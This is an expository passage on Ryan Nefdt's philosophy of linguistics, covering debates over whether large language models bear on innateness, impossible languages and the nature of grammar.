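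### Dual optimization and benchmarks

Chemla and Nefdt use the term "dual optimization" for the two processes that shape LLMs, training and selection. Training adjusts one model's weights so that it predicts text better, and researchers usually compare this to a child's learning. Selection happens across generations of models, as developers keep the designs that perform well and discard the rest. The comparison with children leaves out selection, which may have given the surviving models biases that suit language.

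Benchmarks, the standard tests on which developers compare models, connect the two processes. A typical grammar benchmark consists of pairs of sentences that differ in one detail, and a model passes if it assigns a higher probability to the grammatical one. Some models have passed tests of how question words relate to distant parts of a sentence, a relation that linguists considered hard to learn from examples alone. Nobody had trained the models on these tests, so their success seemed to show that they could learn the relation from ordinary text.

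Chemla and Nefdt think this overlooks how developers use the results. If developers keep the models that pass, the benchmark becomes a hidden training goal, even if no model is trained on its sentences. Failures also influence development. Some models did badly on sentences like *which papers did you file without reading?*, where *which papers* is the object of both verbs. Such a failure becomes a target for the next generation of models, so their success will be weaker evidence about what can be learned from text alone. Chemla and Nefdt compare this to publication bias in psychology, where researchers publish only the experiments that worked.

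They would like more tests of how models learn, to supplement tests of what models can do after training. In 2023 Linnea Evanson and colleagues found that the order in which a language model mastered certain constructions partly matched the order in children. For example, the model learned to match verbs to their subjects in statements before questions. This might mean that the order follows from the data, or that selection had already favoured models with suitable biases. If developers start rewarding childlike development, the evidence will become even harder to interpret.

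Chemla and Nefdt describe an experiment that would bear on whether humans have innate biases for language. Researchers would have to agree on what counts as a bias specific to language, pick learners at random from those without one, and show that they learn as humans do from the input that children get. They knew of no attempt to do this, and they argue that until somebody succeeds, the achievements of LLMs cannot settle the question. Their argument is not a defence of Chomsky, whose account of how language evolved Nefdt rejects.

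The argument is persuasive as a warning, but Chemla and Nefdt do not measure how much selection has contributed. Selection for success with language also need not produce biases specific to language. The same basic design works for images and sound, so perhaps it survived because its biases are useful for many kinds of data. A critic of Chomsky could then suggest that general biases are enough for children too. A larger network may contain specialised ones, but this does not fully answer the critic, because the specialised networks might develop during training and the dispute is about what a learner starts with.

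### Impossible languages

Chomsky's theory implies that humans cannot learn some languages, and linguists tested this on people long before they tested it on machines. In the early 1990s, Neil Smith and colleagues taught an invented language called Epun to Christopher, a man with an exceptional gift for languages. Neither he nor the comparison groups could learn the rules that ignored sentence structure. Christopher also struggled with some rules that used structure but are not found in any known language.

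In 2023 Andrea Moro, whose brain-imaging work Nefdt had already criticised, and his colleagues claimed that LLMs learn impossible grammars just as well as human ones. If so, LLMs lack a limitation that is central to human language. The claim seems somewhat plausible at first, because a transformer receives words with their positions and nothing obvious in its design favours hierarchical structure.

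Julie Kallini and colleagues tested it in 2024. According to Chemla and Nefdt, the team altered English sentences to create languages ranging from clearly impossible to natural. At one extreme they shuffled the words at random, so that *the dog sees a cat* might become *sees cat the a dog*. Languages in the middle had unnatural word orders or reversed sentences, like *cat a sees dog the*. The team then trained small versions of GPT-2 on altered versions of a dataset called BabyLM. In all three experiments, the models favoured natural grammatical rules over impossible ones. The dispute is about biases rather than ability, so a small model with limited data is a reasonable place to look, although GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is no guide to what current LLMs can do.

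Chemla and Nefdt accept that the result counts against Moro's claim. A learner might be able to acquire any language and still need more data for some than for others. But they don't think the result makes LLMs good models of human learning. GPT-2 descends from networks developed to handle real languages, so it unsurprisingly learns those languages more easily. They call LLMs "Frankenstein versions of us", built to resemble humans. The experiments may even suggest that producing a learner with biases like ours takes considerable effort.

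Chemla and Nefdt also present evidence for the opposite view. A model that has learned English will usually complete *the capital city of France is* correctly. Researchers have found that certain strings of nonsense words, called autoprompts, produce the right capital more often than the English phrase does when placed around a country's name. Chemla and Nefdt conclude that a model trained on English also learns a "secret language", which they consider an impossible language because no human would learn it from the same sentences.

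This is good evidence that LLMs generalise differently from people, but "language" may be too strong a word for these strings. Researchers find them by searching for whatever produces the desired answer, and a set of strings found this way need not have a grammar. Nobody can search a human brain this way, so it is hard to know whether people have anything comparable. Chemla and Nefdt recognise part of this problem, noting that one might expect such a search to succeed almost by design.

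Others have since defended LLMs as evidence about language. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) respond to the argument, which they find in Moro and others, that neural networks can approximate any pattern, so their success with language is uninformative. Ptolemy's astronomy had a similar weakness, because enough added circles could reproduce almost any planetary motion. Futrell and Mahowald answer that language models have learned real grammatical structure. In *the keys to the cabinet are on the table*, for example, the verb must agree with *keys* even though *cabinet* is closer. GPT-2 gave the correct verb a higher probability in nearly all such cases, while people produce the right form about 85% of the time. As recently as 2015, some generative linguists maintained that statistical methods could not distinguish certain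 grammatical questions from ungrammatical ones without built-in formal structure.

Chemla and Nefdt would agree that the comparison with Ptolemy fails, since they think every network has biases. But while Futrell and Mahowald take a model's success to support theories that people learn language gradually from use, Chemla and Nefdt think one must first ask how the model got its biases.

Van Oostendorp and D'Alessandro also compare LLMs to the products of evolution and deny that LLMs refute Chomsky, but in their analogy the evolutionary process is training itself. They treat each adjustment of the weights as a small mutation and prediction error as the pressure that selects among these mutations. The analogy is looser than Chemla and Nefdt's because a training algorithm calculates which way to change the weights, whereas mutations arise whether or not they help, and because training involves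 one model at a time rather than a competing population.

Their version predicts that if training gives an LLM something like the knowledge that Chomsky thinks children are born with, a trained model should learn an unfamiliar human language from relatively little data but have trouble learning an impossible one. Kallini's experiments do not test this, because she used the altered languages in her models' initial training. A proper test would start with a model already trained on human languages and then try to teach it an invented one, as Smith did with Christopher.

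## The Bristol fellowship and work since 2024

Nefdt held the Bristol fellowship, which the University of Cape Town dates from 2024 to 2026, while remaining a professor in Cape Town. He continued to teach there, and his publications from these years list both universities.

James Ladyman, whose structural realism Nefdt had used since his thesis, works at Bristol. In 2007 Ladyman and Don Ross used Dennett's idea of real patterns to explain what exists according to any science. In *Patterns All The Way Up*, Ladyman calls the idea central to that project. Nefdt's 2023 book applied the same combination of structural realism and real patterns to language, and the book's requirement that a grammar identify indispensable structures also follows Ladyman and Ross. Nefdt and Harold Kincaid have since written a chapter on real patterns and causality, which PhilPeople's *University of Bristol Department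 of Philosophy* page lists under 2026.

### What linguistics can teach philosophers of science

In his earlier books, Nefdt used the philosophy of science to understand linguistics. In *The Philosophy of Linguistics*, a short book for Cambridge University Press, Nefdt (2025) asks instead what philosophers of science can learn from linguistics. He compares linguistics with the cognitive, social and biological sciences, then discusses general topics such as scientific revolutions and explanation. His two case studies are LLMs and infinity. On infinity, he keeps the thesis's view that an infinite grammar can model a finite language.

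Nefdt thinks philosophers of science have paid too little attention to the debate about how children learn grammar. Adults rarely tell children which sentences are ungrammatical, so it is unclear how children learn what not to say. Nick Chater, Anne Hsu and others suggest that a learner looks for the minimum description length, choosing the grammar that minimises the combined length of the grammar itself and the data described using it.

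For example, suppose that a rule against some form takes 20 bits to state. Without the rule, the learner must treat two forms as equally likely each time, so recording which one occurred takes one bit. Once the same form has occurred 21 times, the description is shorter with the rule, even though nobody has corrected the learner. This is close to Nefdt's own account of grammars as compression, but applied to the child instead of the linguist.

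Nefdt suggests that the debate about LLMs' relevance to linguistics should pay more attention to what scientific models are. He and Ladyman developed this suggestion in a preprint dated 22 January 2026.

### What a model has to do

In *Are AI language models scientific models of language?*, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) start from three points on which philosophers of science largely agree: models simplify, scientists can use several models of one system, and a model need not represent causes or mechanisms. Nefdt had already applied these points to grammars.

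Their main example is the Newtonian model of Mercury's orbit, which is a good model despite its omissions and errors. It treats Mercury and the Sun as points, and it includes the force of gravity without explaining how gravity travels between them. Astronomers discovered in the nineteenth century that its predictions are slightly wrong, and Einstein's general relativity later explained the error. The model leaves out Mercury's magnetic field, so it can't be used to study how the planet interacts with the solar wind. It also places the Sun at rest, an assumption nobody has to take literally.

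Ladyman and Nefdt argue that models can also capture modal structure, meaning the facts about what can, must or would happen in a system, including its laws, causes and probabilities. Kepler's model of the solar system puts Venus inside the Earth's orbit, so it predicts that Venus will show a full set of phases, like the Moon. A list of past observations might record the same phases, but in Kepler's model they must occur. Kepler described only motions. Newton added the force that causes them, and general relativity added an account of how gravity travels. Even Earth-centred astronomy captured a little modal structure, because it identified regularities that allowed accurate predictions.

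With such a low threshold, it is easy to show that LLMs capture modal structure. Ladyman and Nefdt say that a collection of texts must have modal structure or it would not be predictable, so any model that reliably predicts text captures some of it almost by definition. It is harder to tell how much an LLM captures, and whether that structure belongs to the language or only to the texts. Ladyman and Nefdt consider LLMs good models of their training texts and decent models of language learning, and are cautiously optimistic that LLMs also model language itself.

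### Models of texts

Csaba Veres argued in 2022 that LLMs should be called "corpus models". A corpus is a collection of texts. Veres thinks that an LLM models only its corpus, including its biases, because it has nothing else to learn from.

Ladyman and Nefdt reply that a corpus is a sample of what people say and write, so an LLM that can predict text from outside its corpus is a model of more than the corpus. They compare this to cosmologists' statistical models of telescope data, which are also models of the universe.

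They also point out that developers train LLMs further on human feedback and let them use online tools. This point is less convincing, because Veres could count the feedback as more data, and training a model to be helpful and harmless may make its output less representative of how people normally write.

### Learning and innateness

Ladyman and Nefdt begin their discussion of language learning with Mark Gold's 1967 proof that, for some sets of possible languages, no strategy lets a learner identify every language in the set. Gold imagined a learner who encounters one grammatical sentence after another and revises a guess about the language each time. Suppose the language might allow at most one *very* before *intelligent*, or at most two, or any other maximum, or might have no maximum. A learner who always takes the longest string so far as the limit will never guess that the language is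 unlimited. A learner who does guess that there is no limit may be wrong, and no later sentence will reveal the mistake, because every sentence of a limited language also belongs to the unlimited one.

Many linguists concluded that children, who get little correction, must be born with some knowledge of grammar. Ladyman and Nefdt follow Lisa Pearl in doubting that Gold's learner resembles a child. They also cite Shalom Lappin and Stuart Shieber, who argued in 2007 that learners need only weak biases, such as the expectation that words fall into classes. Ladyman and Nefdt think the usual poverty-of-the-stimulus arguments fail if such biases are enough. They say that LLMs "inherit these weak biases", and that the models' success is therefore a reason to question strong claims of innateness.

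This reasoning is hard to reconcile with what Nefdt and Chemla argued in 2024, that the achievements of LLMs cannot settle whether humans have innate biases for language. The conclusions are compatible, since one can question a claim without refuting it. But Lappin and Shieber wrote ten years before the first transformer, so their work does not show that transformers have only weak biases. Ladyman and Nefdt also do not discuss Nefdt and Chemla's warning that selection by developers may have given LLMs biases that suit language.

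The minimum-description-length learner partly avoids the difficulty, because its bias toward short descriptions is explicit and not specific to language. But researchers still choose the grammars available to it, and they could build linguistic assumptions into that choice.

Millière and Buckner (2026), in *The Philosophy of Language Models*, separate two claims in the dispute. LLMs count against the claim that nobody could learn syntax from data even in principle. But the poverty-of-the-stimulus argument is about the data children actually get, and LLMs train on far more words than any child hears. Ladyman and Nefdt similarly concede that children also learn from sights and sounds, and that human memory has limits that LLMs lack. LLMs are therefore decent models of learning only under idealised conditions, so they can show what is possible for a learner but not how children actually learn.

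Futrell and Mahowald (2026) draw a different conclusion in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, their reply to 25 commentaries on their earlier defence of language models, including one by Nefdt and Ladyman. They say that LLMs count against the view that a learner's biases must be specific to language and must rule some grammars out completely, but not against innate biases as such. Chemla and Nefdt's warning applies only to the first half of that view. Selection might have made an LLM's biases specific to language, but the LLM would still show that a learner with enough data can learn using preferences instead of absolute limits.

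### Competence and performance

Generative linguists have another reason to doubt that LLMs model language. They want to explain competence, but the texts LLMs are trained on record performance. The philosopher Gabe Dupre argued in 2021 that competence cannot be recovered by treating performance as competence plus noise, because the two are different kinds of thing.

Dupre holds that competence is a psychological structure, and that what people say also depends on their memory and goals. People say *Met Poppy at the office* without a subject, and ask *James said what?*, although generative linguists do not think these forms correspond to grammatical rules. Conversely, the grammar permits sentences nested so deeply that nobody could say them. Linguists also posit silent elements, such as the trace a word leaves when it moves, that nobody is likely to discover from a corpus.

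Ladyman and Nefdt answer that many linguists reject this conception of their subject, including those who work on construction grammar and dynamic syntax. They add that if texts revealed nothing about competence, most of computational linguistics would be irrelevant too. A committed Chomskyan might accept that. A better reply is that generative linguists also depend on performance. When speakers judge whether a sentence is grammatical, memory and attention affect their answers, and linguists have to separate these effects from competence.

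Ladyman and Nefdt accept a weaker version of Dupre's point, that predicting the next word is unlikely to reveal the mechanisms behind human speech. They claim only that LLMs can capture some of the modal structure of language without revealing those mechanisms, as Kepler described orbits without describing forces. This is enough to make LLMs relevant to the study of language, but it will not persuade a linguist who thinks that a language is the mechanism behind speech.

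### The evidence from syntax, meaning and conversation

Ladyman and Nefdt avoid having to define language by looking for three features that most linguists accept: hierarchical structure, compositionality and implicature.

Their evidence on hierarchy includes a 2016 experiment by Tal Linzen and colleagues, who trained a network to predict whether a verb would be singular or plural. It was right 99% of the time, and 82% of the time when up to four distracting nouns, like *cabinet* in *the keys to the cabinet*, came between the subject and the verb. But the network was an earlier type than an LLM, and the researchers trained it on the correct answers for this one task. Its success shows that a network can learn agreement, but not that an LLM will learn it from predicting text.

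They also cite Ethan Wilcox and colleagues, who tested networks on sentences like *who did Linda say Vinesh met?*, where *who* belongs in the gap after *met*. Wilcox's team measured surprisal, which is log<sub>2</sub>(1/*p*) for a word with probability *p*. A word with a probability of 1 in 8 has a surprisal of 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has 10 bits. Surprisal rose when another word filled the gap, as in *who did Linda say Vinesh met Thabo?* These networks also predated today's LLMs.

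Millière and Buckner describe better evidence. Researchers trained language models only on text where subjects stood next to their verbs, and the models still made verbs agree with their subjects in new sentences with many words in between. In another experiment, researchers erased information about grammatical number from a model's internal activity, and its agreement got worse, so the model must have been using that information.

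Such experiments help answer Nefdt's 2020 puzzle because they test how a network produces its output. Nefdt was more doubtful about this method in 2020, but he and Ladyman now see it as one of the main scientific attractions of LLMs. Linguists who study aphasia have to wait for brain damage to occur, but they can damage an LLM deliberately and measure the effect.

The evidence on compositionality is more mixed. Transformers do much better than earlier networks on tests like Lake and Baroni's, in which a network turns commands such as *jump twice* into actions such as JUMP JUMP. Michael Lepori and colleagues found that networks often divide a task into subtasks and use a separate subnetwork for each. This is evidence about how networks carry out a task, but a subnetwork that handles a subtask does not necessarily represent a meaningful part of a sentence.

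An implicature is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it, as when a lecturer's only comment on a student's essay is that the handwriting is neat. Here Ladyman and Nefdt rely mainly on tests of whether LLMs can keep track of what other people believe. GPT models did well on most of these tests, and in one study they outperformed children aged 7 to 10. This is the weakest part of the case, because keeping track of beliefs may be necessary for understanding implicatures but is a different ability, and the tests may have been in the models' training data.

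Some linguists still deny that LLMs have learned syntax. Elliot Murphy and colleagues told models to pretend that *glart* means both a kind of alien and the act of pleasing, then asked whether *Glarts glarts glart glarts glarts* is grammatical. Futrell and Mahowald reply that even professional linguists would find the question confusing. They also report that Claude Opus 4.6 gave the answer Murphy's team wanted. Even a wrong answer would not show that a model had failed to learn the grammar, because explaining grammar is a different skill from using it.

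Ladyman and Nefdt conclude that LLMs, as models of language, may lie somewhere between Ptolemy's and Kepler's models of the solar system. The comparison fits their evidence on syntax reasonably well.

Research of this kind also needs a way to identify the system being studied. A finding about ChatGPT might apply to one version, to every version, or only to the conversation in which the researcher tested it. In *Counting (on) large language models*, Jones, Ladyman and Nefdt (2026) argue that much of the literature assumes an answer to this question without a framework for counting models. They propose four levels of analysis, based partly on an analogy with software.

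### Linguistic relativity

In 2025 Oxford University Press published *Linguistic Relativity*, which Nefdt wrote with Jeff Pelletier, one of his co-authors on the Stanford Encyclopedia entry. Linguistic relativity is the hypothesis, often associated with the linguist Benjamin Lee Whorf, that the language people speak influences how they think or perceive.

The evidence has a mixed record. Lera Boroditsky and colleagues reported in 2003 that grammatical gender affects how people describe objects. For example, German speakers, whose word for *key* is masculine, described keys differently from Spanish speakers, whose word is feminine. But Pullum showed in 1989 that the popular claim about the number of Eskimo words for snow had grown with each retelling and had little basis.

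In April 2026 Nefdt discussed what AI can add to the debate in episode 58 of the podcast *History and Philosophy of the Language Sciences*. The episode's reading list includes work by Boroditsky and Pullum as well as research on neural networks, such as a 2024 paper in which Minyoung Huh and colleagues argue that networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on similar representations of the world.

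LLMs are an interesting test case for linguistic relativity because they get most of their information about the world through language. Researchers could train the same model design on different languages and compare the results. If Huh and colleagues are right, the differences should shrink as models improve, which would count against a strong form of relativity, at least in machines. Futrell and Mahowald cite evidence that models already have some abstract grammatical representations that apply across languages. But relativity is about thought as well as grammar. People can also see and touch the things they talk about, so language may shape an LLM more than it shapes a person.

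It is also uncertain how much a system can learn about the world from sequences of symbols. Researchers trained a GPT model to predict legal moves in the board game Othello without giving it the rules, and found what looked like a representation of the board inside it. Others think rough heuristics explain the result better. Ladyman and Nefdt mention the experiment alongside Daniel Rothschild's proposal that language makes general reasoning easier for LLMs because it is already a compressed representation. They reserve judgement on whether the modal structure of language includes information about reasoning.

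### The inaugural lecture

Nefdt gave his inaugural lecture as a professor in Cape Town, "Language, Patterns and Automata: The Algorithms Behind Linguistic Reality", in 2026. According to the University of Cape Town's *UCT lecture unpacks patterns shaping linguistic reality* (2026), he described linguistics as a "structural enterprise", closer to mathematics and computer science than to biology or sociology. He also called languages biologically real patterns and compared them to ant colonies, economies and flocks of birds, so his structural view does not make him a Platonist.

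He described grammars as lossy compression, which discards irrelevant as well as redundant information. In the earlier example of a thousand alternating digits with five errors, the phrase plus a list of the errors is lossless because one can recover every digit from it, while the phrase alone is lossy. If grammars are lossy, a linguist can leave out slips of the tongue and unfinished sentences without making the grammar a worse model. The linguist still needs a reason for treating something as irrelevant, and mentalists and nominalists will disagree about what to discard.

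Nefdt began the lecture with the Game of Life and the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation. In Schelling's model, people of two groups live on a grid and move if too few of their neighbours belong to their own group. Even if everyone would be content in a mixed area, the groups soon separate almost completely. Nefdt suggested that languages likewise emerged from simple rules of coordination, then changed the human brain and evolved with human cultures.

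In their commentary, he and Ladyman had used the Game of Life to argue against Futrell and Mahowald. In the game, complex patterns emerge from simple rules, whereas Futrell and Mahowald treat linguistic theory as a tidy description of something complicated and messy, whether a brain or an LLM. Nefdt and Ladyman asked whether this view gets real patterns backwards, and whether the patterns are in the language or in the head.

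Futrell and Mahowald answer that beliefs are a better comparison than the Game of Life. Most people believe that the moon is not made of cheese, but they have probably never thought about it, and nothing in the brain may correspond to that belief. Attributing it to them still helps predict what they will say. This is a good answer to the charge of getting real patterns backwards, since Dennett devised the idea for beliefs and the brain is complex. But it does not settle where the patterns are. Nefdt locates them in the linguistic community, where simple rules of coordination could exist even if every speaker's brain is complicated. However, the rules of the Game of Life are known from the start, and Nefdt acknowledged in his lecture that in real life people have to "reverse engineer" them.
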